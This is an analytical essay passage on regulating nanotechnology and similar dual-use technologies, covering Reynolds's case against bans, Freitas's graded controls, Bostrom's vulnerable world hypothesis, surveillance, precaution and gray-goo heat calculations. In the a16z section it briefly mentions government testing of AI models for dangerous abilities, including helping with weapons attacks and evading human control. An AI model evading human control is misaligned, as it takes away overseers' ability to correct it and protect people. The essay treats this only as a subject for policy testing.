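In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), the American law professor Glenn Harlan Reynolds argued in detail against Joy's proposal to relinquish research. He thought a ban would have to be draconian and would still face four problems, which he called definition, concealment, bureaucracy and perfection.

A ban on nanotechnology is hard to define because researchers use the word for many things. A ban on building assemblers alone would leave people free to do nearly all the work that leads to one, and would only push the final stages into secrecy. A broad ban would catch chip manufacturing and much of biotechnology. A ban could instead target a dangerous ability. In *Molecular Manufacturing*, Freitas (2006), a nanotechnology researcher, proposes a moratorium on self-copying machines that forage for their own materials. He would exempt computer simulations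 of them and let the rest of the field go ahead. His definition would still leave related research legal, as Reynolds warned. That gap is serious if the aim is to stop people from acquiring the knowledge, but less so if the aim is to control finished machines.

Reynolds noted that secret research would be easy to conceal because the field's main tools were computers and inexpensive microscopes, which laboratories often built themselves. Inspectors would find no enrichment plant, unusual chemicals or odd organisms. He accepted that such signs would appear as the work advanced, but thought it would then be too late for a ban to be credible. Licensing of finished machines could start at that later stage, when inspectors would have more to see. The best experiments still place only a few atoms at a time, so a laboratory hiding a microscope would still be far from building a weapon.

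The problem of bureaucracy applies to licences almost as much as to bans. Scientists whose work came near the forbidden area would need approval in advance, and the delays would slow legitimate research without stopping anyone who worked in secret. Officials could reduce these delays by defining the forbidden area narrowly and answering applications quickly, but they couldn't eliminate them, and Reynolds was right to count them as a drawback.

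He thought the biggest problem was that a ban would have to be perfect. He argued that a ban that prevented 99.999% of research but missed a few projects in hostile states would do just as much harm as no ban and bring no benefit. Those states would have a monopoly on a powerful technology, and everyone else would lack countermeasures. Freitas similarly argues that attempts to block research will fail and will slow down the responsible groups who would have developed defences.

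Whether this argument extends to individuals and small groups depends largely on how many of them there are. Suppose *n* groups try to make a weapon and each has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 20 groups, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%, and a rule that stopped 15 of them would cut it to about 5%. With 10,000 groups, a rule that stopped nine in ten would still leave 1,000, and the chance would be above 99.99%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate when Reynolds's argument holds. Imperfect controls can help a great deal while few people are both willing and able to attack, but may achieve almost nothing once thousands are.

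Reynolds and Kopel (2000) had earlier argued in *Wait a Nano-Second…* that a ban could make matters worse, drawing on a history of biological warfare by the science writer Ed Regis. In their account, the United States and the Soviet Union both gave biological weapons a low priority until they agreed to a treaty outlawing them in 1972. The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its programme and turned smallpox into a weapon, because cheating offered a decisive advantage if the Americans kept their word. They thought outlawing nanotechnology would likewise give outlaws an additional incentive to develop it.

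The Soviet programme is a strong warning against trusting a treaty that has no inspectors. It is weaker evidence about terrorists, because a state in an arms race gains when its rival disarms, while someone who wants to kill everyone in a city wants the weapon whether or not others are allowed to have it. Reynolds and Kopel also observed that nobody had used those weapons, and they credited politics and culture. They concluded that nanotechnology would pose little danger in a free, prosperous and peaceful world. That is some reassurance about governments, but less about individuals, since Kaczynski grew up in a free and prosperous country.

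### Britain's explosives law

In a passage that Freitas quotes, Reynolds wrote that Britain passed an act in 1875 "barring all private experimentation in explosives and rocketry". According to Reynolds, this is why German missiles bombarded London in the Second World War, rather than British missiles bombarding Germany.

The *Explosives Act 1875* set up a licensing system with exceptions for research, so it can't show what happens when a government bans research. It required manufacturers to make gunpowder in an existing or licensed factory, but it exempted anyone who made a small quantity for a chemical experiment and not for practical use or sale. A person could also keep up to 30 pounds of gunpowder for private use. The act extended its gunpowder rules, with changes, to other explosives. Section 45, as reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, allowed the occupier of a licensed factory to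 make a new explosive on a small scale for trial if he notified the government.

Reynolds has a better case on rocketry. The *Explosives Act 1875* counted rockets as explosives, and its exemption for chemical experiments probably didn't cover someone who built a rocket to fly it. Wikipedia's article on the act quotes the astronomer Patrick Moore, who believed it had effectively stopped British rocket pioneers from doing practical experiments while Wernher von Braun and his colleagues were working in Germany.

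The act seems to have discouraged amateurs without stopping them altogether. According to Gatland's *Rocket Propulsion* (1945), the Manchester Interplanetary Society, which enthusiasts founded in 1936, carried out many experiments with powder rockets before the war. But the Bulletin of the British Interplanetary Society (1938) described a June 1937 court case against members of the Manchester society, partly to keep other over-enthusiastic members from clashing with the law.

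The rest of Reynolds's story does not fit the German record well. The missiles that hit London came from an army programme under an artillery officer, Walter Dornberger, and the Nazi government had banned private rocket experiments in 1934. Germany built the weapon because its army paid for it, at a time when German amateurs had less freedom than British ones. Reynolds could fairly answer that von Braun had belonged to a private rocket society, which had about 500 members and flourished before the ban. A country that discourages hobbyists may lose engineers it later needs. This harm from licensing is real, but much smaller than the one Reynolds described.

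### Keeping the research secret

A government that gave up on a ban might try to restrict the technology to its armed forces. Reynolds thought this would tempt military planners, because steamships, repeating rifles and high explosives had given the Western powers almost unchallenged supremacy in the nineteenth century. His precedent was the American Atomic Energy Act, under which some information is "born classified", meaning that it is illegal to disclose from the moment somebody discovers it.

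He retold two stories about how this worked. A small company with no government contracts tried to patent an invention and learned that it included a highly classified idea. The law then barred the company from its own invention until the government had investigated and cleared its staff. In 1953 a scientist who had left the atomic programme did some calculations in his own laboratory, realised that the results would be secret, and asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a safe to keep them in. His letter caused turmoil because he had broken the law by doing the calculations without a security clearance.

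Reynolds expected such rules to cause even more trouble in nanotechnology, where far more people would have the relevant knowledge and could experiment cheaply. He also thought secrecy would make the weapons more dangerous, since civilian engineers find faults in the open and a classified programme gets less safety oversight. He worried too that if the Pentagon controlled a cure for cancer or old age, it could offer treatment to its political supporters, and that even a false rumour of this might damage democracy.

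This is a strong case against a military monopoly, but most defenders of licensing can accept it, because a licence to sell fabricators doesn't make anyone's calculations illegal. The political danger is harder for them to dismiss. Phoenix and Treder's plan for factories under central control would also let a few officials decide who may make which medicines, and those officials might use that power for their own ends.

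### Rules that defeat their own purpose

Even a well-meant regulation can have the opposite of its intended effect. Reynolds cites three examples from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls them paradoxes of the regulatory state.

Very strict laws can lead to very little regulation. American law set such demanding standards for workplace poisons that the responsible agency, facing enormous costs for itself and industry, had controlled only ten of the many suspect substances when Sunstein wrote in 1990. A law requiring officials to eliminate every possible misuse of a fabricator might fail the same way, because they would never manage to write the rule. A more modest standard might protect people better.

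Strict rules for new products can also prolong old dangers. If new cars have to be much cleaner, and therefore cost more, people keep driving dirty old ones. This argument applies only partly to nanotechnology weapons. Heavy regulation of fabricators would keep older factories running, with whatever pollution and accidents they cause, but those factories don't give their customers a new way to destroy a city. To decide whether the total danger had risen, an official would have to weigh nearly certain deaths from pollution and accidents against a catastrophe that may never happen.

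Sunstein's remaining paradox is that requiring companies to use the best available technology gives them less reason to invent something better, since they would have to pay to install it. For example, if the law made every manufacturer adopt the best available lock for a fabricator's software, a manufacturer might prefer that nobody discover a better one. Officials could avoid this by setting a level of security and letting companies choose how to reach it.

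Reynolds concluded that regulators should move in small steps and learn from experience. That is sensible advice for most industries, but it works only if early failures are small enough to learn from.

Regulation may also serve the wrong people. In *Minimizing the harm of nanotech regulation*, a post on his personal blog, the stock-market investor Peter (2007) predicted that governments would cite the risk of weapons to justify heavy regulation of molecular manufacturing. Companies that profit from existing factories could then use that justification to stop ordinary goods from becoming as cheap as software. He gave no evidence that anyone was planning this, but the companies would have an obvious incentive. Suppose a furniture company cited terrorism in a campaign to ban printing chairs at home. Legislators could reject that ban and still restrict machines that copy themselves. The company's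 motive is a reason to examine the wording of a law closely, but it doesn't make the weapons less dangerous.

### What Reynolds would allow

Opponents of regulation can quote Reynolds at length, but he only partly shares their view. He wrote that the real problem with nanotechnology outside the laboratory is abuse, not accident, and for that reason he was willing to restrict people in advance. He suggested letting only licensed, dependable professionals work with the riskiest systems, such as general-purpose machines that can copy themselves. He compared this with the rules on explosives, and warned that determined offenders would get round such rules through substitutes, theft, bribery or blackmail. He also considered export controls, which he thought had been modestly effective in some areas, though nanotechnology would be harder to control than nuclear materials. Manufacturers could build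 in limits on how many times a machine may copy itself, and software that records every change.

He objected much more strongly to controls on knowledge. Regulating research for safety seemed legitimate to him, but he thought regulating it to keep people from learning something would probably conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. His preferred model was the guidelines that biologists developed for recombinant DNA in the 1970s, with modest rules and a strong civilian research community.

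He most admired that model's professional self-regulation. If people in a field share a sense of what is acceptable, he argued, each of them becomes a kind of regulator and may notice misconduct that no official would see. They may also follow moral rules where the law cannot be enforced. This gives real protection against a colleague who starts behaving strangely, but almost none against a customer who buys a finished machine and has no contact with people in the field.

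The Foresight Guidelines were an attempt to write such norms down before the technology existed. They began at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, where Reynolds was one of twelve participants. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced the first public version that June, two months after Joy's essay appeared. Under that version, developers should not make replicators that can copy themselves in the natural environment, and should design their systems so that people can trace any replicator and limit its spread. Insurers could offer discounts to companies that complied. Developers should also, whenever possible, supply the means of molecular manufacturing only to responsible actors who had agreed to the guidelines. This last guideline is in effect an advance control, with companies instead of the government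 deciding who qualifies.

Later drafts of the guidelines were more open to legal enforcement. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) turned the principles into scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments could rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. He called professional norms a first line of defence and accepted that "hard laws" would at times be appropriate. He repeated the argument that a ban would have to be perfect, since even one that was 99.99% effective could leave the technology with the 0.01% who ignored it. But he also acknowledged that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get round most guidelines and built-in controls, so defence might also require active monitoring. He hoped the guidelines would eventually become specific enough to support a legally enforceable system, perhaps with certified laboratories,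 surprise inspections and stiff penalties.

Jacobstein also reported that industry had been reluctant to accept the guidelines because they openly discussed long-term risks and possible regulation. This shows a weakness of relying on self-regulation alone. A company that signs up may pay for precautions its competitors avoid, and may frighten its investors by admitting that precautions are necessary, so anyone who mainly wants to sell quickly has good reason not to sign.

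### Hammers and AI models

Investors and technology companies now make a similar case about artificial intelligence. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the large American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault (2025) argued that governments have long regulated what people do with technology rather than how engineers make it. The law punishes someone who attacks another person with a hammer, but it doesn't set special rules for making hammers. Legislators also didn't put regulatory burdens on the basic protocols of the internet, though they held people responsible for crimes committed with them.

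Perault thought existing laws already covered most harmful uses of AI, since none has an exception for AI, and that governments should fund their enforcement, including any technical training prosecutors need. Rules on how developers build AI models would leave a criminal's liability unchanged, while hurting small companies that can't afford to assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, as a large competitor can. Consumers would then have fewer products to choose from.

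The firm has a financial interest in this argument because it invests in startups, including AI companies, and development rules would raise their costs. That doesn't make Perault wrong. Large companies may well gain from rules that only they can afford, and he has reason to notice it. But an investor profits if the technology spreads quickly, and bears only a small part of the loss if someone uses it for mass murder.

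His hammer analogy is persuasive for the harms he lists, such as fraud, violations of civil rights and the sharing of intimate images without consent. A fraud victim can go to court, and the prospect of prison may deter the next fraudster. But hammers are unsuited to mass killing, and legislators do regulate the manufacture and possession of more dangerous things, as they did with explosives in 1875. Freitas describes a range of such rules, which become stricter as the possible damage grows. Anyone can buy a highway flare, ordinary fireworks are lightly regulated, most American states let only licensed professionals use larger fireworks, and treaties limit nuclear explosives to a handful of countries.

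A fabricator or an AI model is harder to place on this scale because the same machine can do both harmless and terrible things. Perault could say that this makes it more like a computer than a bomb. Freitas's reasoning suggests judging it by what the most dangerous ordinary user could do with it. If he could do no more harm with it than with a hammer, the law can treat it like a hammer. To find out, someone has to test the machine before that user gets it.

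The firm has since accepted part of this. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* still begins with punishing harmful uses, but it also suggests that a federal technical office could test AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or evading human control. The tests would help policy follow "evidence, not headlines".

a16z goes further on cyberattacks, arguing that AI creates no "net-new incremental risk" because defenders get stronger too. Yet it accepts that AI could let people with minimal skills attack critical infrastructure, which until now only the most sophisticated states and criminal organisations have done. Its conclusion doesn't follow, because even if defenders and attackers gain equally in skill, the number of capable attackers may rise from a few dozen to many thousands. A hospital that repels nearly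 all of them can still lose its records to one. The claim would be even harder to defend for biological weapons, since an attacker might need to succeed only once, whereas defenders would have to develop, make and distribute a treatment.

The proposal also leaves open what officials should do with a bad result. Suppose the testing office found that a new model could guide an untrained person through a biological attack. In its discussion of these tests, a16z asks for a proportionate response but does not say whether the government could block the model's release.

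## Arguments for controlling dangerous capabilities in advance

Supporters of advance controls would let the government block such a model or an unrestricted fabricator. They argue that the police can cope with dangerous people as long as few of them can do much damage. A technology that gives millions of harmless buyers the means for mass killing also gives it to the few dangerous ones.

### If nuclear bombs were easy to make

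Bostrom gives the best-known version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He attributes this to luck rather than care, and points out that people cannot uninvent a technology.

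Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb could have been made from a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and before long any inventive science student could have worked out the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess the reason. It could have banned glass, but broken pieces would have remained everywhere. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what would happen destroy many cities, and the survivors live without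 glass or electricity, under constant surveillance and frequent police raids. In the pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb.

The example shows how much the control of nuclear weapons has depended on physics, though it is deliberately impossible and so isn't evidence that any such technology exists. Only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote, and he partly credits treaties for keeping the number low. Those treaties worked because inspectors could look for rare materials, and inspections would have failed if a bomb could be made from glass and a battery.

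### The hypothesis

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- Governments can't watch people closely enough to stop practically every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
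- No world authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. He calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. In a population of about eight billion, 15% is 1.2 billion people. That share is more than double the share killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. An attack that killed a million people, like the one in the licensing example, would cause only 1/1,200 of the deaths needed to meet this threshold. A government could therefore have good reason to license fabricators even if the hypothesis is false.

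Bostrom's first type of vulnerability concerns individuals and small groups. It exists if a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A technology that does more damage per attack can meet this definition even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people could build one small, bulky nuclear bomb in a year, Bostrom thinks most cities might escape destruction. But if the same team could in the same time make a disease that killed billions after one release, he expects that civilisation would probably end within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

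He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He does not claim that fabricators would create this type of vulnerability, and he names atomically precise manufacturing only as something that might tempt states to strike each other first.

### One attacker among millions

The formula for groups trying to make a weapon also works for a whole population, and Bostrom observes in a note that the result approaches certainty as the number of people grows. Suppose *N* people are able to carry out an attack, and each has a chance *q* of doing so in a given year. The chance that they all stay peaceful is 1 − *q* multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance of at least one attack is

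1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

If *q* is 1 in 10 million, an invented figure, the results are:

| People able to attack | Yearly chance of at least one attack |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | About 1% |
| 1 million | About 10% |
| 10 million | About 63% |
| 100 million | Above 99.99% |

The lower rows include more people who could act on a violent wish, but those people are no more violent than the people in the top row.

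In this formula, intent-based law reduces *q* through police who deter or arrest attackers, while advance controls such as licensing reduce *N*. Suppose fabricators raised the number of capable people from 1,000 to 10 million. Policing alone could keep the yearly chance at 1 in 10,000 only if it stopped 9,999 of every 10,000 attackers whom police would previously have missed. A licensing scheme that limited unrestricted machines to 100,000 people would lower the chance to about 1% without better policing, if the licence holders were no more dangerous than everyone else.

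The formula assumes that people decide independently, but attackers copy each other. Bostrom expects that after one attack the idea would occur to people everywhere. With 10 million capable people, the chance of an attack in a randomly chosen year would fall from 63% to 10% if nobody attacked in nine years out of ten and everyone was ten times as likely as average to attack in the tenth. But the world should expect about ten attacks in that tenth year. If copying is common, attacks would come less often than the formula predicts, but more of them might come together.

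The 63% estimate also assumes that the ten-millionth person to own a fabricator is at least as skilled as the first specialist. An attacker needs both the wish to kill and the ability to succeed, and people who have one may seldom have the other. If only one attempt in a hundred worked, the chance of a successful attack among 10 million people would be about 1% a year instead of 63%. A machine that did the difficult work for its owner would raise that chance again.

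Nobody has measured *q*. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide, but he offers no data.

He also doubts that making people less violent would help much. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk of devastation by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. One attacker might be able to kill a million people, ten million or everyone alive, and he treats each tenfold step as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of attackers then prevents devastation only if all of them together could devastate civilisation but half of them could not. There are about four tenfold steps between a million deaths and everyone alive, and halving covers only three-tenths of one step, or about 8% of the range.

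The same reasoning weakens the case for licences, since a rule that kept the weapon from half the attackers would achieve no more. A rule that kept it from 99 in 100 would cover two steps, or about half the range. The case for licences is stronger if the aim is to prevent an attack on a single city. When the yearly chance of an attack is small, halving the number of people who could carry one out roughly halves that chance.

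### Has it become easier for one person to kill many?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts the trend behind these worries. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that many people in the technology world were warning that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers, but he had yet to see a data series that showed this for any of these technologies. He cited the writer Kevin Kelly's claim that a person working alone can't kill more people today than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear bomb were about equal in theoretical lethality per dollar, and that there was no strong trend in the damage done by small groups.

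These observations are evidence against the claim that the danger from individuals is already growing. They are weaker evidence about a machine that nobody has built, because a single invention can break a trend. Nobody could have predicted Hiroshima from a chart of the bombs that air forces dropped up to 1944. Supporters of controls who dismiss the historical record for this reason still need other evidence, such as engineering calculations, because otherwise the same argument could justify restrictions on any technology.

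Hanson also worried that "bad cases make bad law", because it is very hard to weigh an extreme but unlikely disaster that would justify more government against one that would justify less. Bostrom had said almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger government because he thought people already knew them well. Hanson replied that someone who looks for new benefits of government in the distant future should look for new drawbacks there too. He thought existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and gave the response to nanotechnology as a case worth studying. He wanted to improve governments' abilities first, so that people could have the benefits of government without its harms, but he did not conclude that governments should do nothing.

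### Watching everyone

The more general of the two remedies Bostrom discusses is to leave the semi-anarchic condition altogether, through extremely effective policing inside each country and an authority that could make every country take part. His example of such policing is the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send everything to computers for analysis. If the software flags something suspicious, an official watches the recording and may send the police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. It might save more than that by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

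Nick Bostrom gives no overall verdict on mass surveillance, though critics sometimes write as if he had recommended it. A reader's comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he calls it necessary only if somebody invents a biological weapon that could kill billions in a single use. The comment is right that his claim is conditional. But he also argues that the reason to want a surveillance system grows roughly in proportion to the probability that his vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and that governments might have to build the system before anyone has identified a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Building the system would take many years, while a dangerous discovery might give governments only hours or days to act. He raises the possibility of building it early and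 leaving it mostly switched off.

Bostrom himself calls this risk "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that were used only with a warrant for many years, until someone panicked or malicious came to power. Such a system could protect a dictator from rebellion or help an intolerant majority silence everyone else. A world government that fell into the wrong hands might never let anyone try a better arrangement.

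He replies that engineers could design the system to work only if several independent bodies agreed, and to show each official only what that official needed. A careful project in calm times might also prevent a worse one in a crisis. He expects that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even if surveillance did raise the risk of tyranny, he thinks protection from black balls might be worth that risk.

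The reply about a crisis is psychologically plausible, but it assumes that a frightened government would be content with the system it inherited, when it might remove the safeguards and use the cameras. The arithmetic of many attackers also applies to governments. If there were a 1% chance each year that somebody in power would turn the system against the population, the chance of this happening within a century would be about 63%, the same as the yearly chance of an attack among 10 million capable people. A dictator with such a system might also be impossible to remove. These risks are too great to justify universal surveillance against a danger as uncertain as nanotechnology weapons.

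### Supervised suppliers

The other kind of remedy is much milder. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that the public would not own the machines that make it. Governments could also license amateur biologists, check the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories, and require suppliers to identify their customers. An equivalent for molecular manufacturing would be a supervised workshop that checked customers' designs before making what they ordered. People would lose some privacy and convenience, but they could still get laptops and medicine without anyone having an unrestricted fabricator at home.

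Such measures would help most while a technology is new. At first it may be so hard to use that only the staff of one type of laboratory could misuse it, and screening a few hundred job applicants is much easier than screening millions of citizens. The delay also gives engineers time to build defences. Bostrom proposes a general principle of differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For instance, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth making bomb material easier to produce. He would also encourage better detection of disease outbreaks.

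He warns that targeted measures cover only some dangers and may not work for long. American laboratories must vet employees who handle dangerous germs, but an attacker can look for a country with laxer rules. The American rules also focus on samples of the germs, although information and equipment increasingly matter more.

Information is especially hard to control because people can spread it with good intentions. Suppose a thousand researchers know how to make a weapon, and 999 of them think it would be wrong to publish the design. The remaining researcher may believe that publication would help defenders, and can publish it alone. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Vetting the researchers for malice would not prevent it, because the one who publishes means well.

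### International regulation without a ban

In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007), James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, tried to solve the problem of countries with lax regulation. He agreed with Joy that the dangers were real and that even a slight chance of such a disaster should be taken seriously. But he thought governments would never ban technologies that might cure diseases and provide clean energy. He also pointed out that new technology may protect people from natural catastrophes, such as epidemics and asteroid impacts, so giving it up might be more dangerous over several decades than developing it.

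Hughes therefore proposed international agencies that could inspect laboratories and verify that each country enforced the rules, backed by penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. He cited a plan by the Harvard biologist George Church under which DNA-making machines would carry electronic locators, block the production of dangerous germs and go only to approved laboratories. Manufacturers would encrypt the software of fabricators, and only vetted engineers could access it. Companies that profited from the risky technologies would pay a special tax to fund research on safety and defence, since investors see little profit in preventing a disaster that may never happen.

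His model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes the safety of civilian nuclear power and investigates countries that may be using it to hide a weapons programme. He admitted that nanotechnology would be much harder to inspect, because a dangerous laboratory could be far smaller than a bomb factory. Governments have resisted strict inspections even where inspecting would have been easier. The United States and Russia never agreed to let each other inspect nuclear sites at any time and place. In 2001 the United States left talks on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect the secrets of its biotechnology companies.

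This history weakens Hughes's case against a ban. He rejected one because governments would not adopt it, but his own agencies would need powers that governments have refused to hand over since 1947, when Albert Einstein called for a world authority. Hughes conceded that his proposal might sound just as quixotic, but answered that campaigners had won regulation of toxic chemicals and unsafe cars by investigating, informing the public and pressuring politicians. The comparison isn't reassuring, because those campaigners could point to people who had already died, and Hughes insisted that this time the rules must come before the disaster.

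He is more persuasive about tyranny. He argued that free societies are better at finding dangerous work because trade unions and civic groups can investigate a laboratory and raise the alarm, which citizens of an authoritarian state can't do. He thought the main threats were secret military programmes and groups that hide in closed countries. If so, a government that silenced its critics in the name of safety would lose some of its best informants. But those informants would be little help against an owner who worked alone at home, because no colleague would see what he was making.

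Freitas would avoid a general ban on molecular manufacturing by regulating it according to danger, as the law does with fireworks. His strictest rules would prohibit all self-copying machines except those that are "inherently safe", meaning they cannot evolve and would not compete with living things for resources. One way to achieve this is to make the machines depend on instructions transmitted from outside and on an ingredient that does not occur in nature.

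This proposal is better than a ban on the whole field because most buyers could still get what they wanted. But people can misuse products from the lower grades. Freitas gives the example of hijackers who flew civilian airliners into buildings. He recommends more monitoring, so that the authorities notice misuse early, and defences prepared in advance. His grades would also give little protection if customers could alter a safe machine after buying it.

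### Catastrophes on both sides

A regulator who doesn't know how likely an attack is can't decide what to do simply by being careful. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Cass Sunstein (2003), the legal scholar whose paradoxes Reynolds used against heavy regulation, argued that the strongest versions of that principle are paralysing because every possible step carries some risk. They would forbid the sale of fabricators but also forbid banning them, since a ban might prevent someone from making a life-saving medicine.

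Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, argued that when a catastrophe is possible it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. He gave three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss is, for example by treating a small chance as zero. Politicians also put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits long after they have left office. Finally, regulators may face uncertainty rather than risk, meaning that nobody can say how probable the harm is.

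*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) argues that when harm cannot be undone and regulators lack information, they should pay now for the "option" of preventing it later. For example, the law might require every fabricator to have a serial number and a way for its maker to switch it off. Including these features from the start would cost little, whereas a government could hardly recall millions of machines that lacked them. However, whoever controlled the switch could shut down a political opponent's machine.

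The legal scholars Beyleveld and Brownsword go further in *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*. They argue that when regulators know only that the chance of harm lies somewhere between zero and one, precautions are rational if the harm would be worse than needlessly losing the technology's benefits. By this test, a government could restrict fabricators, since losing a city is worse than waiting a few more years for cheap electronics. But the test compares only the sizes of the two losses, so an official using it would treat a one-in-a-trillion danger like a one-in-ten danger whenever she couldn't tell which she faced. The test is also inconclusive if the restriction might itself lead to a catastrophe.

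A ban on research could increase expected deaths by preventing people from developing defences, as Reynolds warned. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 1% chance over the next decade of an attack that would kill 3 million people without defences but 1 million with them. If research is free and the defences are built, the expected number of deaths is 10,000. A ban that halved the chance of an attack but also stopped the defences would raise that number to 15,000. To reduce expected deaths, the ban would have to cut the chance of an attack by more than two-thirds. If requiring a licence to sell fabricators cut the chance by only a fifth but left research free, expected deaths would fall to 8,000.

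A regulator who looked only at the worst case would not reach this result, because an attack remains possible under all three policies. She has to estimate probabilities, however roughly, and consider how each rule would affect the defences. Sunstein's principle is a useful warning against ignoring small chances of enormous harm, but she can't use it to choose between two policies that both carry such chances. A City Journal review of his book *Worst-Case Scenarios* noted that he doesn't clearly answer whether the United States should invade Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons from terrorists.

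The comparison also changes if defences don't work. An attack would then kill 3 million people under any of the policies, and the ban would lead to fewer expected deaths than the licence (15,000 against 24,000). Joy thought nobody could build a shield in time, but Freitas concluded that defences against replicators should be feasible, though they would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

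## Engineering studies of nanotechnology weapons

Freitas's confidence in defences came largely from a calculation he published in April 2000, the same month as Joy's essay. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, he asked how quickly replicators in the wild could consume every plant and animal on Earth, and whether anyone would notice in time.

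### Heat as a warning

He estimated that the smallest machine able to feed on living things would need about 70 million atoms and would take at least 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing slows the copying, a population with a starting mass of *M*₀ reaches a mass of *M* after a time

*t* = *τ* × ln(*M* / *M*₀)

where *τ* is the copying time and ln is the natural logarithm. One replicator would weigh about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, and the carbon in all living things would be enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of them. The logarithm of that ratio is about 76, so the whole process would take 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

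Replicators drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would need nearly a month to reach the far side of the world. But Freitas didn't rely on this limit on their spread, because replicators released in several places would have shorter distances to cover.

Heat is harder to avoid. Taking molecules apart and rebuilding them wastes energy, and Freitas used Drexler's estimate of 100 megajoules (MJ) for each kilogram of finished machine, about five times what a kilogram of wood releases when it burns. He put the mass of all living things at 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, so converting it would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth can get rid of that heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more into space. If its average temperature rose by 4°C, it would radiate about 10¹⁶ extra joules every second, and the heat would take

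5 × 10²³ / 10¹⁶ = 5 × 10⁷ seconds

to escape, which is about 20 months. Freitas chose 4°C because he thought climate scientists would notice a rise of that size immediately. Faster replicators would make the planet hotter still and so give themselves away sooner. If they heated it past the boiling point of water, they would also boil the living things they fed on.

Very slow replicators might not warm the planet noticeably, but they would need many years, and inspectors could look for them in soil and water samples. Freitas estimated that replicators would also have to destroy between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter each year just to outpace plant regrowth.

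He concluded that vigilant monitoring would give early warning in every case he examined. This conclusion is least convincing for machines that float in the air and run on sunlight. By his figures, they would cover the sky about three and a half hours after first dimming sunlight by 1%. He hoped that sensitive dust monitors would detect them much earlier. His clean-up plan would require building a million launch sites, roughly one per town, and stocking them with defensive robots before an attack. The robots would take about 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once.

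Besides a moratorium on foraging replicators, Freitas recommended continuous infrared monitoring by satellite for unexplained hot spots and a long research programme on defences. A defender of intent-based law could accept the monitoring and research without conceding that licences are justified, because monitoring and research don't restrict anyone.

### Finney's objections

In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message to an online discussion list, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to the debate but doubted his conclusions. He thought the 20-month case absurd because it assumes that replicators would multiply slowly enough to avoid warming the planet and that people would not notice New York had disappeared.

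He also questioned the figure of 100 MJ. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection would try to waste less energy, and plants already waste only 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they take in. Drexler thought that 0.1 MJ might be possible in theory. The time available for a defence shrinks in the same proportion. If the Earth's average temperature rose to 27°C, Freitas's method would give these times:

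| Energy wasted per kilogram | Time to consume all living things |
|---|---|
| 100 MJ | About 7 months |
| 10 MJ | About 3 weeks |
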